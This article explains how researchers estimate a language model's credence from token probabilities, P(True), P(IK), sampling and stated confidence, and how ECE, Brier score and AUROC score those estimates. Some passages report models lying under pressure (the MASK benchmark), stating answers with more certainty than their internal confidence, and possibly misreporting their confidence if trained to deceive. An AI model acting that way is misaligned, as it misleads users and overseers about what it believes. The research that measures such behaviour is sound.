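# Inferring a language model's credence from its reasoning trace

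## What is a model's credence, and how is an estimate of it scored?

A large language model is a program trained on a large body of text to extend a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers have tried to infer from that reasoning and other signals how strongly a model believes its answer.

An agent's credence in a claim is the strength of its belief in that claim, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. For example, someone has a credence of 0.8 in rain tomorrow if they are as sure of it as they are of drawing a red marble from a bag of four red marbles and one blue. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, observe that scientists now routinely attribute credences to language models and generally mean it literally. They think it plausible, though unproven,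 that models have credences. Whether or not models do, the published methods output numbers between 0 and 1, and someone has to decide what those numbers measure.

Language models already compute probabilities in the course of writing, but these are probabilities of text. The fragments, or tokens, include words, parts of words and punctuation marks. At each step the network computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a final layer rescales the logits into token probabilities that add up to 1. A weighted lottery then selects one token, the program adds it to the text, and the cycle starts again. In Keeling and Street's example, the question of who directed *Fight Club* might yield "David" and, on the next pass, "Fincher". The probability of a whole answer, made up of the tokens $w_1, \ldots, w_n$, to a question $q$ is the product of the steps:

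$$P(w_1, \ldots, w_n \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the question and the tokens already written. The product shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer. For example, fifty tokens with probability 0.8 each give about 0.000014. Researchers therefore often take the $n$-th root before comparing answers of different lengths.

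Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that a token probability measures uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, so it is not yet a credence in the claim. A model certain of who the first US president was could still divide its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer variants, and each would look doubtful on its own. Adding up the variants' probabilities is sometimes feasible for a short answer, but a complex claim has too many variants. An alternative is to put the proposed answer in the prompt and ask whether it is correct, so that only one token's probability is needed. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, call the resulting probability of "True" P(True). Their P(IK), for "I know", is the probability, predicted before any answer is proposed, that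 the model will answer the question correctly.

The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation, describes a model that restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. In its example, a model asked for the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 writes three lines of division and the result, 21, before starting its reply.

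A trace also changes what the token probabilities mean. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025), a paper on bias in language models' simulated coin flips, notes that after a chain of thought the probability of an answer $x$ is $p(x \mid \text{reasoning for } x)$ rather than $p(x)$. Once the trace has arrived at 21, the model will usually give the token "21" a probability near 1, so that probability carries little information about how much doubt there was during the reasoning.

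### What an observer can see

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, distinguishes black-box methods, which use only the output text, from grey-box methods, which also use some internal signals such as token probabilities or logits. White-box methods can use anything inside the network, including its activations, the numerical states it computes while processing text. The survey also separates methods that need one output from methods that need many, which take much more compute.

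With the text of a single run, an observer can simply take the model at its word. Verbalised confidence is a level of confidence that the model states in its output, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". An observer can also score the wording for decisiveness, meaning how certain it sounds, or hand the text to a reader model, a second language model that sees nothing else and estimates the first model's answer or confidence. (A judge model, by contrast, grades or compares outputs, for instance by deciding whether an answer matches the answer key.)

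One way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and measure sampling consistency, the share of runs that give the same answer. Keeling and Street illustrate this with 100 runs of the *Fight Club* question. If 95 runs name David Fincher, the inferred confidence in that answer is about 95%. If 40 name Fincher, 35 Sofia Coppola and 25 Quentin Tarantino, the inferred confidence in Fincher is about 40%.

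Other methods need control over the model or access to its activations. In forced answering, the experimenter cuts a trace short and makes the model answer immediately. In probing, the experimenter trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property from the activations (often whether the answer is right) without changing the model.

Commercial providers withhold much of this. Anthropic returns either a summary of the trace, written by a different model, or an empty field, and no setting returns the raw text. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning of its hosted models, but its developer guide *Reasoning models* describes an optional summary. These summaries may not preserve the hedges in the original trace. Token probabilities can be missing too. In 2025, Microsoft listed them among the features that reasoning models on its cloud service did not support. Outsiders who want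 a raw trace have to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, such as the gpt-oss models covered in OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*.

### Correctness, credence and expressed certainty

Much of the literature uses "confidence" for three quantities that can differ: the chance that an answer is correct, the model's own credence that it is correct, and how certain the text sounds.

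Correctness depends on the answer and the world, and an outsider can estimate it without considering what the model believes. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained a separate model to predict which responses were right, without access to the internals of the models that had answered. On held-out responses from the seven language models whose responses it was trained on, the predictor scored 0.862 on AUROC, a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Such predictions can help people decide which answers to check. But a predictor could score well by recognising hard questions or common mistakes, even though the answering model may have been entirely sure of its answers in those cases.

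A model's wording may not reflect its credence. *The Polite Liar* (2025) describes a model that assigns 70% to its answers on 50 trivia questions and gets 35 right, but flatly says "The answer is X" every time, so the reader never sees the doubt in its probability distribution. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) measures this gap by comparing the decisiveness of each assertion with the model's consistency over repeated samples. The models of the time did poorly on this measure.

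One cannot tell from a number in the output alone which quantity it measures. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) treats the token probability and the stated number as separate measurements and does not assume they are equal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, add that verbalised confidence depends both on whether the model registers its uncertainty internally and on whether it puts that uncertainty into words accurately. If a stated "80%" turns out wrong, the model could have failed at either step.

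Users mostly care whether a model's answer is right, but its credence also matters, partly because it helps identify lies. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief, made so that the receiver will accept it, and inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the truth. Checking statements against the facts cannot separate the two, since a false statement may be sincere. So they asked each model about a fact neutrally, to establish its belief, and again under pressure to mislead. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), so accuracy alone would have been a misleading measure of honesty.

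A model's credence also helps people decide how far to rely on its answer, particularly when nobody knows the correct one. Lin and colleagues mention economic forecasts and open problems in science. In those cases the model's credence may be some of the better evidence available, provided its beliefs have been reasonably accurate on other questions. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) similarly distinguishes errors the model was unsure of, which it could have flagged with an honest hedge, from errors it made with full confidence, which only more knowledge can prevent.

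### Calibration, ECE, Brier score and AUROC

For each of $N$ questions, the standard scores take a confidence $p_i$ and an outcome $y_i$, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 otherwise. The model's credence is not an input unless $p_i$ happens to equal it.

Confidences are perfectly calibrated if, among the answers with confidence $p$, a fraction $p$ are correct:

$$\Pr(y_i = 1 \mid p_i = p) = p$$

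If a model is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a whole set of answers, so a model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this ideal. One sorts the answers into $M$ groups, or bins, of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each bin $B_m$ by its size:

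$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

A lower expected calibration error (ECE) is better, but an estimator can reach zero by always giving the overall accuracy of the dataset. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. ECE also depends on how one draws the bins. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins, whereas *EpiCaR* (2026), a paper on reasoning and calibration, uses bins of equal width, so ECE figures from different papers are not strictly comparable.

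The Brier score avoids the bins. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is again better, and a constant credence of 0.5 scores 0.25. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability of being correct. *EpiCaR* notes that the score splits into calibration, resolution (how much accuracy differs between high-confidence and low-confidence answers) and uncertainty, which depends only on the share of correct answers. The Brier score therefore captures more than ECE but is harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues point out that a perfectly calibrated model will not generally score zero. A score of 0.2 is poor on easy questions but respectable on questions where half the answers are wrong.

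AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, ignores calibration altogether and asks how well confidence ranks the answers. Draw one correct answer $x^+$ and one incorrect answer $x^-$ at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence score $s$, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\bigl(s(x^+) > s(x^-)\bigr) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr\bigl(s(x^+) = s(x^-)\bigr)$$

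AUROC depends only on how the confidences are ordered, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues explain in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026). For example, halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated forecaster badly calibrated without changing its AUROC.

Ranking matters a great deal in practice even when calibration is good. Yona and colleagues found that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 and an error rate of 25%. Withholding enough low-confidence answers to cut the error rate to 5% also meant discarding 52% of the correct answers.

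### An estimator can score well and miss the credence

Suppose a model answers 70% of a long list of questions correctly but holds credence 0.95 in every answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that real models are also generally overconfident in their own answers, right or wrong. For one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user supplied the answer and as high as 60% when the answer appeared as the model's own.

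Suppose two observers estimate this model's credence. One always outputs 0.70. Its ECE is 0, and its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.30^2 + 0.3 \times 0.70^2 = 0.21$. The other always outputs 0.95. Its ECE is 0.25, and its Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.05^2 + 0.3 \times 0.95^2 = 0.2725$. The constant 0.70 scores better on both measures, although it misses the model's credence by 0.25 on every question and the constant 0.95 matches it exactly.

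The Brier scores differ for a simple reason. For a constant estimate $p$ and an accuracy $a$, the score works out as

$$\mathrm{BS} = (p - a)^2 + a(1 - a)$$

and the gap between the two observers is $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, the square of the model's own overconfidence. The scoring rule charges the faithful observer for the model's mistake. A third observer, who has the answer key and outputs 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, takes the pattern to its limit.

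| Estimator | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average distance from the model's credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.70 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.2725 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Answer key (1 or 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.32 |

The Brier score ranks these estimators in the reverse order of their closeness to the model's credence. How well an estimator is calibrated to the truth is therefore not evidence of whether it measures the credence. Scoring against the truth and scoring against the credence favor the same estimate only when the model's credence on each question equals the chance that its answer is right.

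Lin and colleagues concede that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. Keeling and Street distinguish measuring a model's credences from eliciting calibrated probabilities from it, which may be all an engineer needs.

A score for credence would have to compare the estimate with the credence itself. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) gives a formula of roughly this kind, under the name faithful calibration, for a response made up of $L$ assertions $s_1, \ldots, s_L$:

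$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(s_l) - \mathrm{conf}_M(s_l)\bigr|$$

Here $\mathrm{dec}$ is the decisiveness of the wording and $\mathrm{conf}_M$ is the model's internal confidence. The trivia model in *The Polite Liar*, with a decisiveness of 1 and an internal confidence of 0.70, would score only 0.70 despite an ECE of zero. The same formula would score any observer's estimate of the model's confidence if that estimate replaced $\mathrm{dec}$. But nobody can observe $\mathrm{conf}_M$ directly. If sampling consistency is used instead, a model that gives the same weak guess in all of a hundred runs counts as fully confident.

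## Can a model judge its own answers and its own knowledge?

Sampling can also make a capable model look doubtful. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and measured how much they varied, expecting a model that knows an answer to repeat it. On trivia, the answers varied less when the model was right. But on programming problems, the measure became less useful as models grew, because larger models often wrote several different correct programs.

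Most of their work used more direct methods. They asked the model whether an answer it had proposed was true, or trained it to predict whether it could answer a question. The Anthropic team published the results in July 2022. Their four models had 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). All were base models, trained only to continue text and not to act as chat assistants.

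Some of the tests were multiple-choice, mainly BIG Bench, a large and varied set of tasks, and MMLU, which covers dozens of academic and professional subjects. The tests where the model had to write its own answer included TriviaQA (trivia), Lambada (filling in a missing word in a passage), simple arithmetic, GSM8k (school maths word problems) and HumanEval (short Python programs).

### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

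Kadavath and colleagues first checked whether the models' probabilities were calibrated when the possible answers were fixed. They gave each option in the prompt a letter and read off the probability of each letter, which avoided the problem of the same answer being worded in different ways. One prompt asked who the first US president was and offered Barack Obama, George Washington and Michael Jackson.

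In this format the 52-billion-parameter model was well calibrated on BIG Bench. It was also well calibrated on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and on LogiQA, a set of logic questions that language models of the time found hard. Calibration generally improved with model size. It was also better with few-shot prompting, which places some solved examples before the question, than with zero-shot prompting, which gives none. It was worse when the model had to write out the chosen option in full. Across the BIG Bench tasks, accuracy and calibration were not noticeably correlated.

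But choosing from a list only requires a model to compare the options with each other. It could rate Washington far above Obama and Jackson without having a view on whether Washington is correct. The researchers therefore replaced the last option in each question with "none of the above". Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply and calibration got worse. Even the largest model gave the new option too little probability, and showing it twenty solved examples did not help.

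A True/False format worked better. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers showed the model the correct answer and one random wrong answer separately, and asked whether each was true. The largest model was also well calibrated here, except that it was overconfident when its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers reasoned that if the model's judgments are more accurate than chance, and especially if they are calibrated, the probability of "True" indicates whether the model believes the answer. This reasoning uses accuracy as evidence of belief, so it is safe only when the model's beliefs are fairly accurate.

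### P(True), step by step

P(True) applies the True/False format to answers that the model wrote itself:

1. Give the model a question and sample an answer at temperature 1, which means drawing each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.
2. Write a new prompt that repeats the question and adds the sampled answer, for instance "George Washington was the first president", under the label "Proposed Answer".
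3. Ask whether the proposed answer is (A) True or (B) False, and end the prompt with "The proposed answer is:".
4. Read the probabilities that the model gives to (A) and (B) as the continuation. The model does not have to write anything.

The two probabilities need not add up to 1, because the model may give some probability to other text. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, use a common correction:

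$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{A})}{p(\text{A}) + p(\text{B})}$$

If (A) gets 0.60 and (B) gets 0.20, for example, P(True) is 0.75.

Models have more trouble judging their own answers than judging options that someone else wrote. A model's wrong answers tend to be ones it finds plausible, since it produced them. Kadavath and colleagues found that models of every size sorted right answers from wrong ones more easily when a smaller model had written them. The models also had no explicit way to tell whether they had written text that appeared in the prompt.

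When the prompt contained six worked examples that the researchers had written and none from the task itself, P(True) noticeably separated right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. Typical values were close to 50%, and almost all the arithmetic answers, right or wrong, scored above 50%. With twenty examples from the task, the largest model became reasonably well calibrated.

The solved examples improved calibration much more than AUROC, which measures ranking. They may have shown the model how often answers to that kind of question are right, which would let it shift all its probabilities up or down without judging any single answer better. In that case, the better-calibrated number would not be a better measure of what the model had believed about the answer.

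A second improvement was to show the model five of its own sampled answers, listed as "brainstormed ideas", before asking whether one of them was correct. In one example, the question was who the third US president was. The list contained James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the model had to judge whether Monroe was right. Showing the list helped considerably on tasks with short answers. It helped less on GSM8k and HumanEval, where each answer is a whole worked solution or program. This may be because repeated short answers are easy to spot, whereas two correct programs can look quite different. With this method, P(True) probably also reflects sampling consistency, because the list shows how often the model gave each answer.

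To test whether P(True) was useful, the researchers kept only the answers that the model gave a P(True) above 0.5. These were right much more often than the model's answers overall, and the gap widened with model size. They concluded that as models grew, their ability to check answers improved faster than their ability to produce them. This is less clear from the Brier scores, because the smallest models failed almost every hard problem and could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near zero.

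### P(IK): predicting success before answering

P(True) is about whether a given answer is correct, which doesn't depend on the model. P(IK) is about whether the model can answer a question, so it varies from model to model. P(IK) also requires training, whereas P(True) needs only a prompt.

To build the training data, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and marked each one right or wrong. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". These repeated labels work as a single soft label. For a question with $k$ right answers, the training loss for a prediction $p$ is

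$$-\bigl[k \log p + (30 - k)\log(1 - p)\bigr]$$

which is lowest at $p = k/30$, the share of right answers. The prediction comes from a value head, an extra output layer that produces one number instead of a probability for every token. The head can produce a number at any point in the text, but the researchers trained it, and read it, only at the last token of the prompt. They retrained the rest of the model along with it.

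They also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, much as Lin, Hilton and Evans did the same year, but saw no major gains in early experiments.

The training target for P(IK) is a success rate, which can be higher or lower than the model's credence. In an example from Owain Evans, a model asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 could reach a P(IK) of about 0.75 by picking numbers at random. A model that gave the same wrong answer thirty times would have a target of 0, however sure it was.

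On new TriviaQA questions, P(IK) was very well calibrated for the larger models. The researchers then tested the largest model on other tasks, after training it either on TriviaQA alone or on TriviaQA together with arithmetic, Lambada and Python functions from GitHub. They scored a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA only | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA only | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
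|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Lambada | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8k | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the model could partly predict its success on quite different tasks. Its predictions ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions, but their Brier score was worse on arithmetic. The model was mostly underconfident on new tasks, so its probabilities could rank questions well and still be too low.

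A model can rank questions perfectly by P(IK) and still have a poor Brier score. Suppose it can answer half of the questions, and P(IK) is 0.3 for each of those and 0.1 for the rest. Every question it can answer has a higher P(IK) than every question it can't, so the AUROC is a perfect 1. The Brier score is $0.5 \times 0.7^2 + 0.5 \times 0.1^2 = 0.25$, the same as for someone who says 50% every time. On Lambada, the tested model gave uniformly low values, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than 0.25. Its GSM8k score of 0.200 looks better than it should, because the model failed most of those problems, so low predictions were usually right.

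P(IK) might measure only how hard a question is for anyone, but a comparison of two differently trained models suggested that a small part of P(IK) was specific to the model.

### Source documents, hints and partial reasoning

The researchers trained P(IK) on bare questions, but it also changed with other information in the prompt. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?", P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question. Adding the accompanying articles to TriviaQA questions also raised P(IK) on average. Shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer was easier to find in them.

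In the experiment closest to reading a reasoning trace, Kadavath and colleagues added some or all of a worked solution as a hint after each GSM8k problem and measured P(IK) again. Showing more of a good hint generally raised P(IK), and did so more consistently for the model trained on four tasks than for the one trained on trivia alone. Some of the rise occurred because a complete hint ends with the answer, which the model would only have to copy.

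They also tried misleading hints, taken from reasoning that the 52-billion-parameter model had written on the way to a wrong answer. P(IK) was lower with these than with good hints, but they still partly fooled the model. Hints from a different problem lowered P(IK).

The response to bad hints was partly a mistake as a prediction of success, but it is harder to judge whether it reflected the model's credence. A model that follows a flawed argument may become more confident in the conclusion, and a faithful measure of credence should then rise too. The experiment could not settle this because the researchers scored P(IK) only against correct answers.

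### Chat training and the limits of the 2022 results

Kadavath and colleagues also looked briefly at models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards replies that people prefer. These models seemed very poorly calibrated. The researchers had expected this because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on the outputs that earn the most reward.

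A single correction largely repaired the calibration on three different tests. It consisted of dividing every logit $z_i$ by a temperature $T$ before turning the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The researchers used 2.5, which changes a probability of 0.99 on a two-option question to 0.86, and 0.90 to 0.71. The order of the probabilities stays the same, so the RLHF models had apparently kept much of the information about which answers were likely to be right. The correction fits the probabilities to the models' accuracy, but it doesn't establish whether a model's credence was 0.99 or 0.86. The researchers also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

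They listed other limits too. They had tested only a few tasks with open-ended answers. Base models imitate human writing, so the experiments could not distinguish what is true from what people say is true, and a model that knew something people did not might be a very different case. They also did not address deception. A model that had learned to mislead people, for instance because human raters rewarded pleasant falsehoods, could also misreport its confidence, so improvements seen in honest models would no longer be reassuring.

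### Does P(True) work on current models?

Newer results still show that base models are well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training makes their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares base and chat versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. The base models' expected calibration error (ECE), measured on the answer letters, was between 0.04 and 0.10. Chat training raised ECE by about 0.13 on average, and the chat format, with its separate turns for user and assistant, added nearly 0.03 more.

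P(True) also became less calibrated. Its ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.11 for the larger Llama 3.1 model, but from 0.02 to 0.65 for the smaller Gemma 3 model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense link this partly to how benchmarks are scored. As Kalai and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training for high scores rewards confident guesses.

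The chat format also lets models tell their own answers from other people's, which the 2022 models had no way to do. Across the six open-weight models, P(True) averaged about 16 percentage points higher when an answer appeared as the model's own than when the user supplied the same answer. For GPT-5.2, the difference was about 8 points.

The experimenters also asked about all four options of each question in turn, using P(True) and two kinds of stated confidence. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the four confidences added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. These numbers cannot all be the credences of a coherent agent, because only one option can be right and coherent credences would add up to at most 100%.

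Poor calibration would matter less if P(True) still ranked answers well, but on current models it often doesn't. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared P(True) with the model's confidence stated in words, on six tests of reasoning, coding and image questions. P(True) ranked answers worse on all six, for both Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B. They could not run it on Gemini 3.5 Flash or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because they lacked access to those models' token probabilities. Part of the gap may arise because the model stated its confidence at the end of a short written reflection, whereas P(True) comes from a single token.

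Kapikiran and colleagues tested five models on general, academic and medical questions. For four of the models, the AUROC of P(True) was between 0.57 and 0.73. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, it was about 0.50 on all three tests, no better than chance. But the model's token probabilities did contain information about its errors, since the average log-probability of the tokens in its answers reached an AUROC of 0.74 on the medical questions. P(True) may suit GPT-OSS-120B badly because it requires a one-letter verdict, whereas a reasoning model normally writes a trace before answering.

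In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) compared P(True) with a confidence score based on the average log-probability of the tokens in each option. The results differed greatly between tasks as well as models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard science questions, P(True) was far better than the other score for Qwen2.5-7B. On TruthfulQA, it was worse for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a small model trained to reproduce the reasoning of a larger one.

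| Model | Test | P(True) AUROC | Alternative AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU-Pro | 0.697 | 0.785 (stated confidence) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | OlympiadBench | 0.544 | 0.774 (stated confidence) | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-397B | OlympiadBench | 0.550 | 0.827 (stated confidence) | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4.1 | MMLU | 0.622 | 0.592 (token probabilities) | Kapikiran and colleagues |
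| GPT-OSS-120B | MMLU | 0.506 | 0.647 (token probabilities) | Kapikiran and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ARC-Challenge | 0.886 | 0.555 (token probabilities) | Phalod |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | TruthfulQA | 0.494 | 0.614 (token probabilities) | Phalod |

Other tests are similarly discouraging. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports AUROC values of 0.51 to 0.61 for P(True) across three models on questions about data in tables. For the Gemini model, P(True) scored 0.507, while stated confidence scored 0.812. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026), the small model Qwen3-1.7B gave its wrong answers slightly higher values than its right ones, for an AUROC of 0.47. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause. That fits the harm that chat training does elsewhere, but one small model is weak evidence.

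Most of these results come from verdicts the model gave without reasoning first. Zhang and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, and Phalod read the verdict directly from the logits. The results therefore provide little evidence about how P(True) would do if the model first wrote a full trace checking its answer.

The wording of the question matters too. In Phalod's tests on TruthfulQA, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.548 to 0.620 when he framed the task as an audit of the answer.

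Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, got much better results with a variant of P(True) in which they asked the model, in a second call, to write down the probability that its answer was correct. On 99 trivia questions, this gave an AUROC of 0.920 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.959 for Claude Sonnet 5. These figures are imprecise because the models made only nine and eight mistakes, respectively. Rewording the request without changing its meaning moved 4% to 9% of the answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. A model's credence in a fixed answer should not depend on the wording of the request, so at least part of this variation comes from the measurement method.

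"None of the above" has since proved useful. Kapikiran and colleagues showed each model up to four of its own answers plus this option, which the model could not choose. They used only the option's probability, as a sign of doubt. For GPT-4.1 and Ministral-3-3B, the largest and smallest models they tested, this improved the ranking in 11 of 12 comparisons. The result is compatible with the failure in 2022, because a model can give the option too little probability on every question and still give it more when the other options are bad.

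They also found no sign that larger models judge themselves better, contrary to the trend Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022. On MMLU, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.669 for Ministral-3-3B, which has 3 billion parameters, and 0.622 for GPT-4.1. This does not refute the earlier trend, because the 2022 models differed mainly in size, while these five come from different developers. Differences in training could easily hide an effect of size.

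### Does P(IK) work on current models?

P(IK) has held up somewhat better, at least for factual questions. One part of it, the share of a model's sampled answers that are right, is now a research tool. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) uses this share, taken from 20 samples, to control for how well a model knows the answer to a question.

Kadavath and colleagues did not release code for their trained predictor, so later researchers have built their own. In *No Answer Needed* (2025), Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues built predictors for six open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They left the models unchanged and trained a simple probe on the activations at the end of each question, before the model had written anything. The training questions came from TriviaQA, as they did for the original P(IK).

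It transferred well to other factual questions, such as which country a city is in or when a notable person was born. On birth years, its AUROC was 10 to 22 points higher than that of the best alternative, which was either the model's stated confidence or a predictor that used only the text of the question. On GSM8k it performed close to chance, and more training data did not help. The original P(IK) had also transferred poorly from trivia to GSM8k. A model's internal signs of knowing a fact may therefore differ from its internal signs of being able to work out a solution.

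Training a probe directly on mathematics helps, but reasoning models are still hard to predict. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B before it started to answer mathematics problems, at three levels of reasoning effort. They took the most common of five answers as the model's answer. From the lowest level to the highest, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe reached 0.76 at the highest level. But when they predicted the model's success rate on competition problems, the flexible probe did worse than the simple one at every level, and both got worse as reasoning increased.

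One possible explanation is that the problems the model still fails after long reasoning have less in common, which makes them harder to recognise in advance. Another is that success depends more on what happens during the reasoning, such as whether the model detects a mistake. If the second explanation is right, the trace would contain information about the model's chances that a reading taken at the end of the question cannot capture.

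## Can a model be trained to state its confidence in words?

A model can also write down its confidence after reasoning and answering, so a reader needs only the text. In 2022, Lin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, could learn to state its confidence accurately on arithmetic questions, which it answered without writing any reasoning.

The researchers compared three kinds of probability. Verbalised probability is their name for verbalised confidence, which the model gave as either a number such as "61%" or one of five words. The answer logit is the normalised log-probability of the answer, which needs no training. The indirect logit is the log-probability of the word "True" after the question and answer. It resembles P(True), except that the researchers fine-tuned the model to produce it, using answers labelled true or false.

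The CalibratedMath test suite has 21 arithmetic tasks, ranging from addition and rounding to naming a prime number below some limit. These are divided into sub-tasks by the number of digits and the number format ("1000" or "1,000"), because some were predictably harder for GPT-3 than others. It was also difficult for GPT-3 to succeed by copying how people express doubt, because it was much worse than people at questions like 2 × 3 × 7, so human levels of confidence would have been wrong for it.

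The training set, Add-subtract, contained only addition and subtraction questions with one correct answer. One test set, Multi-answer, contained questions with more than one correct answer, such as naming any perfect square below 100. GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on Add-subtract but 65% on Multi-answer, so a well-calibrated model had to become much more confident on the new questions. A second test set, Multiply-divide, contained questions with one correct answer and was slightly harder than the training set.

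### The training label

The training data came from GPT-3's own record:

1. Take a sub-task $T$, such as adding numbers of a certain length, and generate 100 questions.
2. Have GPT-3 answer each one, always choosing the most probable token.
3. Compute the share of correct answers, $\hat{p}_T$.
4. Attach that share, as a percentage, to all 100 answers as their confidence label.

With just over 100 sub-tasks, this gave about 10,000 examples. The researchers held GPT-3's original answers fixed and scored only the confidence.

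In the version with words, each of the five labels stood for a range of 20 percentage points. The researchers first tried "lowest", "low", "medium", "high" and "highest", but switched to the arbitrary names "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" because they worked very slightly better. The results for words are therefore little evidence of how GPT-3 used ordinary expressions of doubt.

The label describes a type of question, not the individual answer. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low label because GPT-3 gets most two-digit multiplications wrong. A model that reproduced such labels perfectly would accurately report its track record but not its credence in the answer, like a person who says "I usually get these wrong" about a problem they know by heart.

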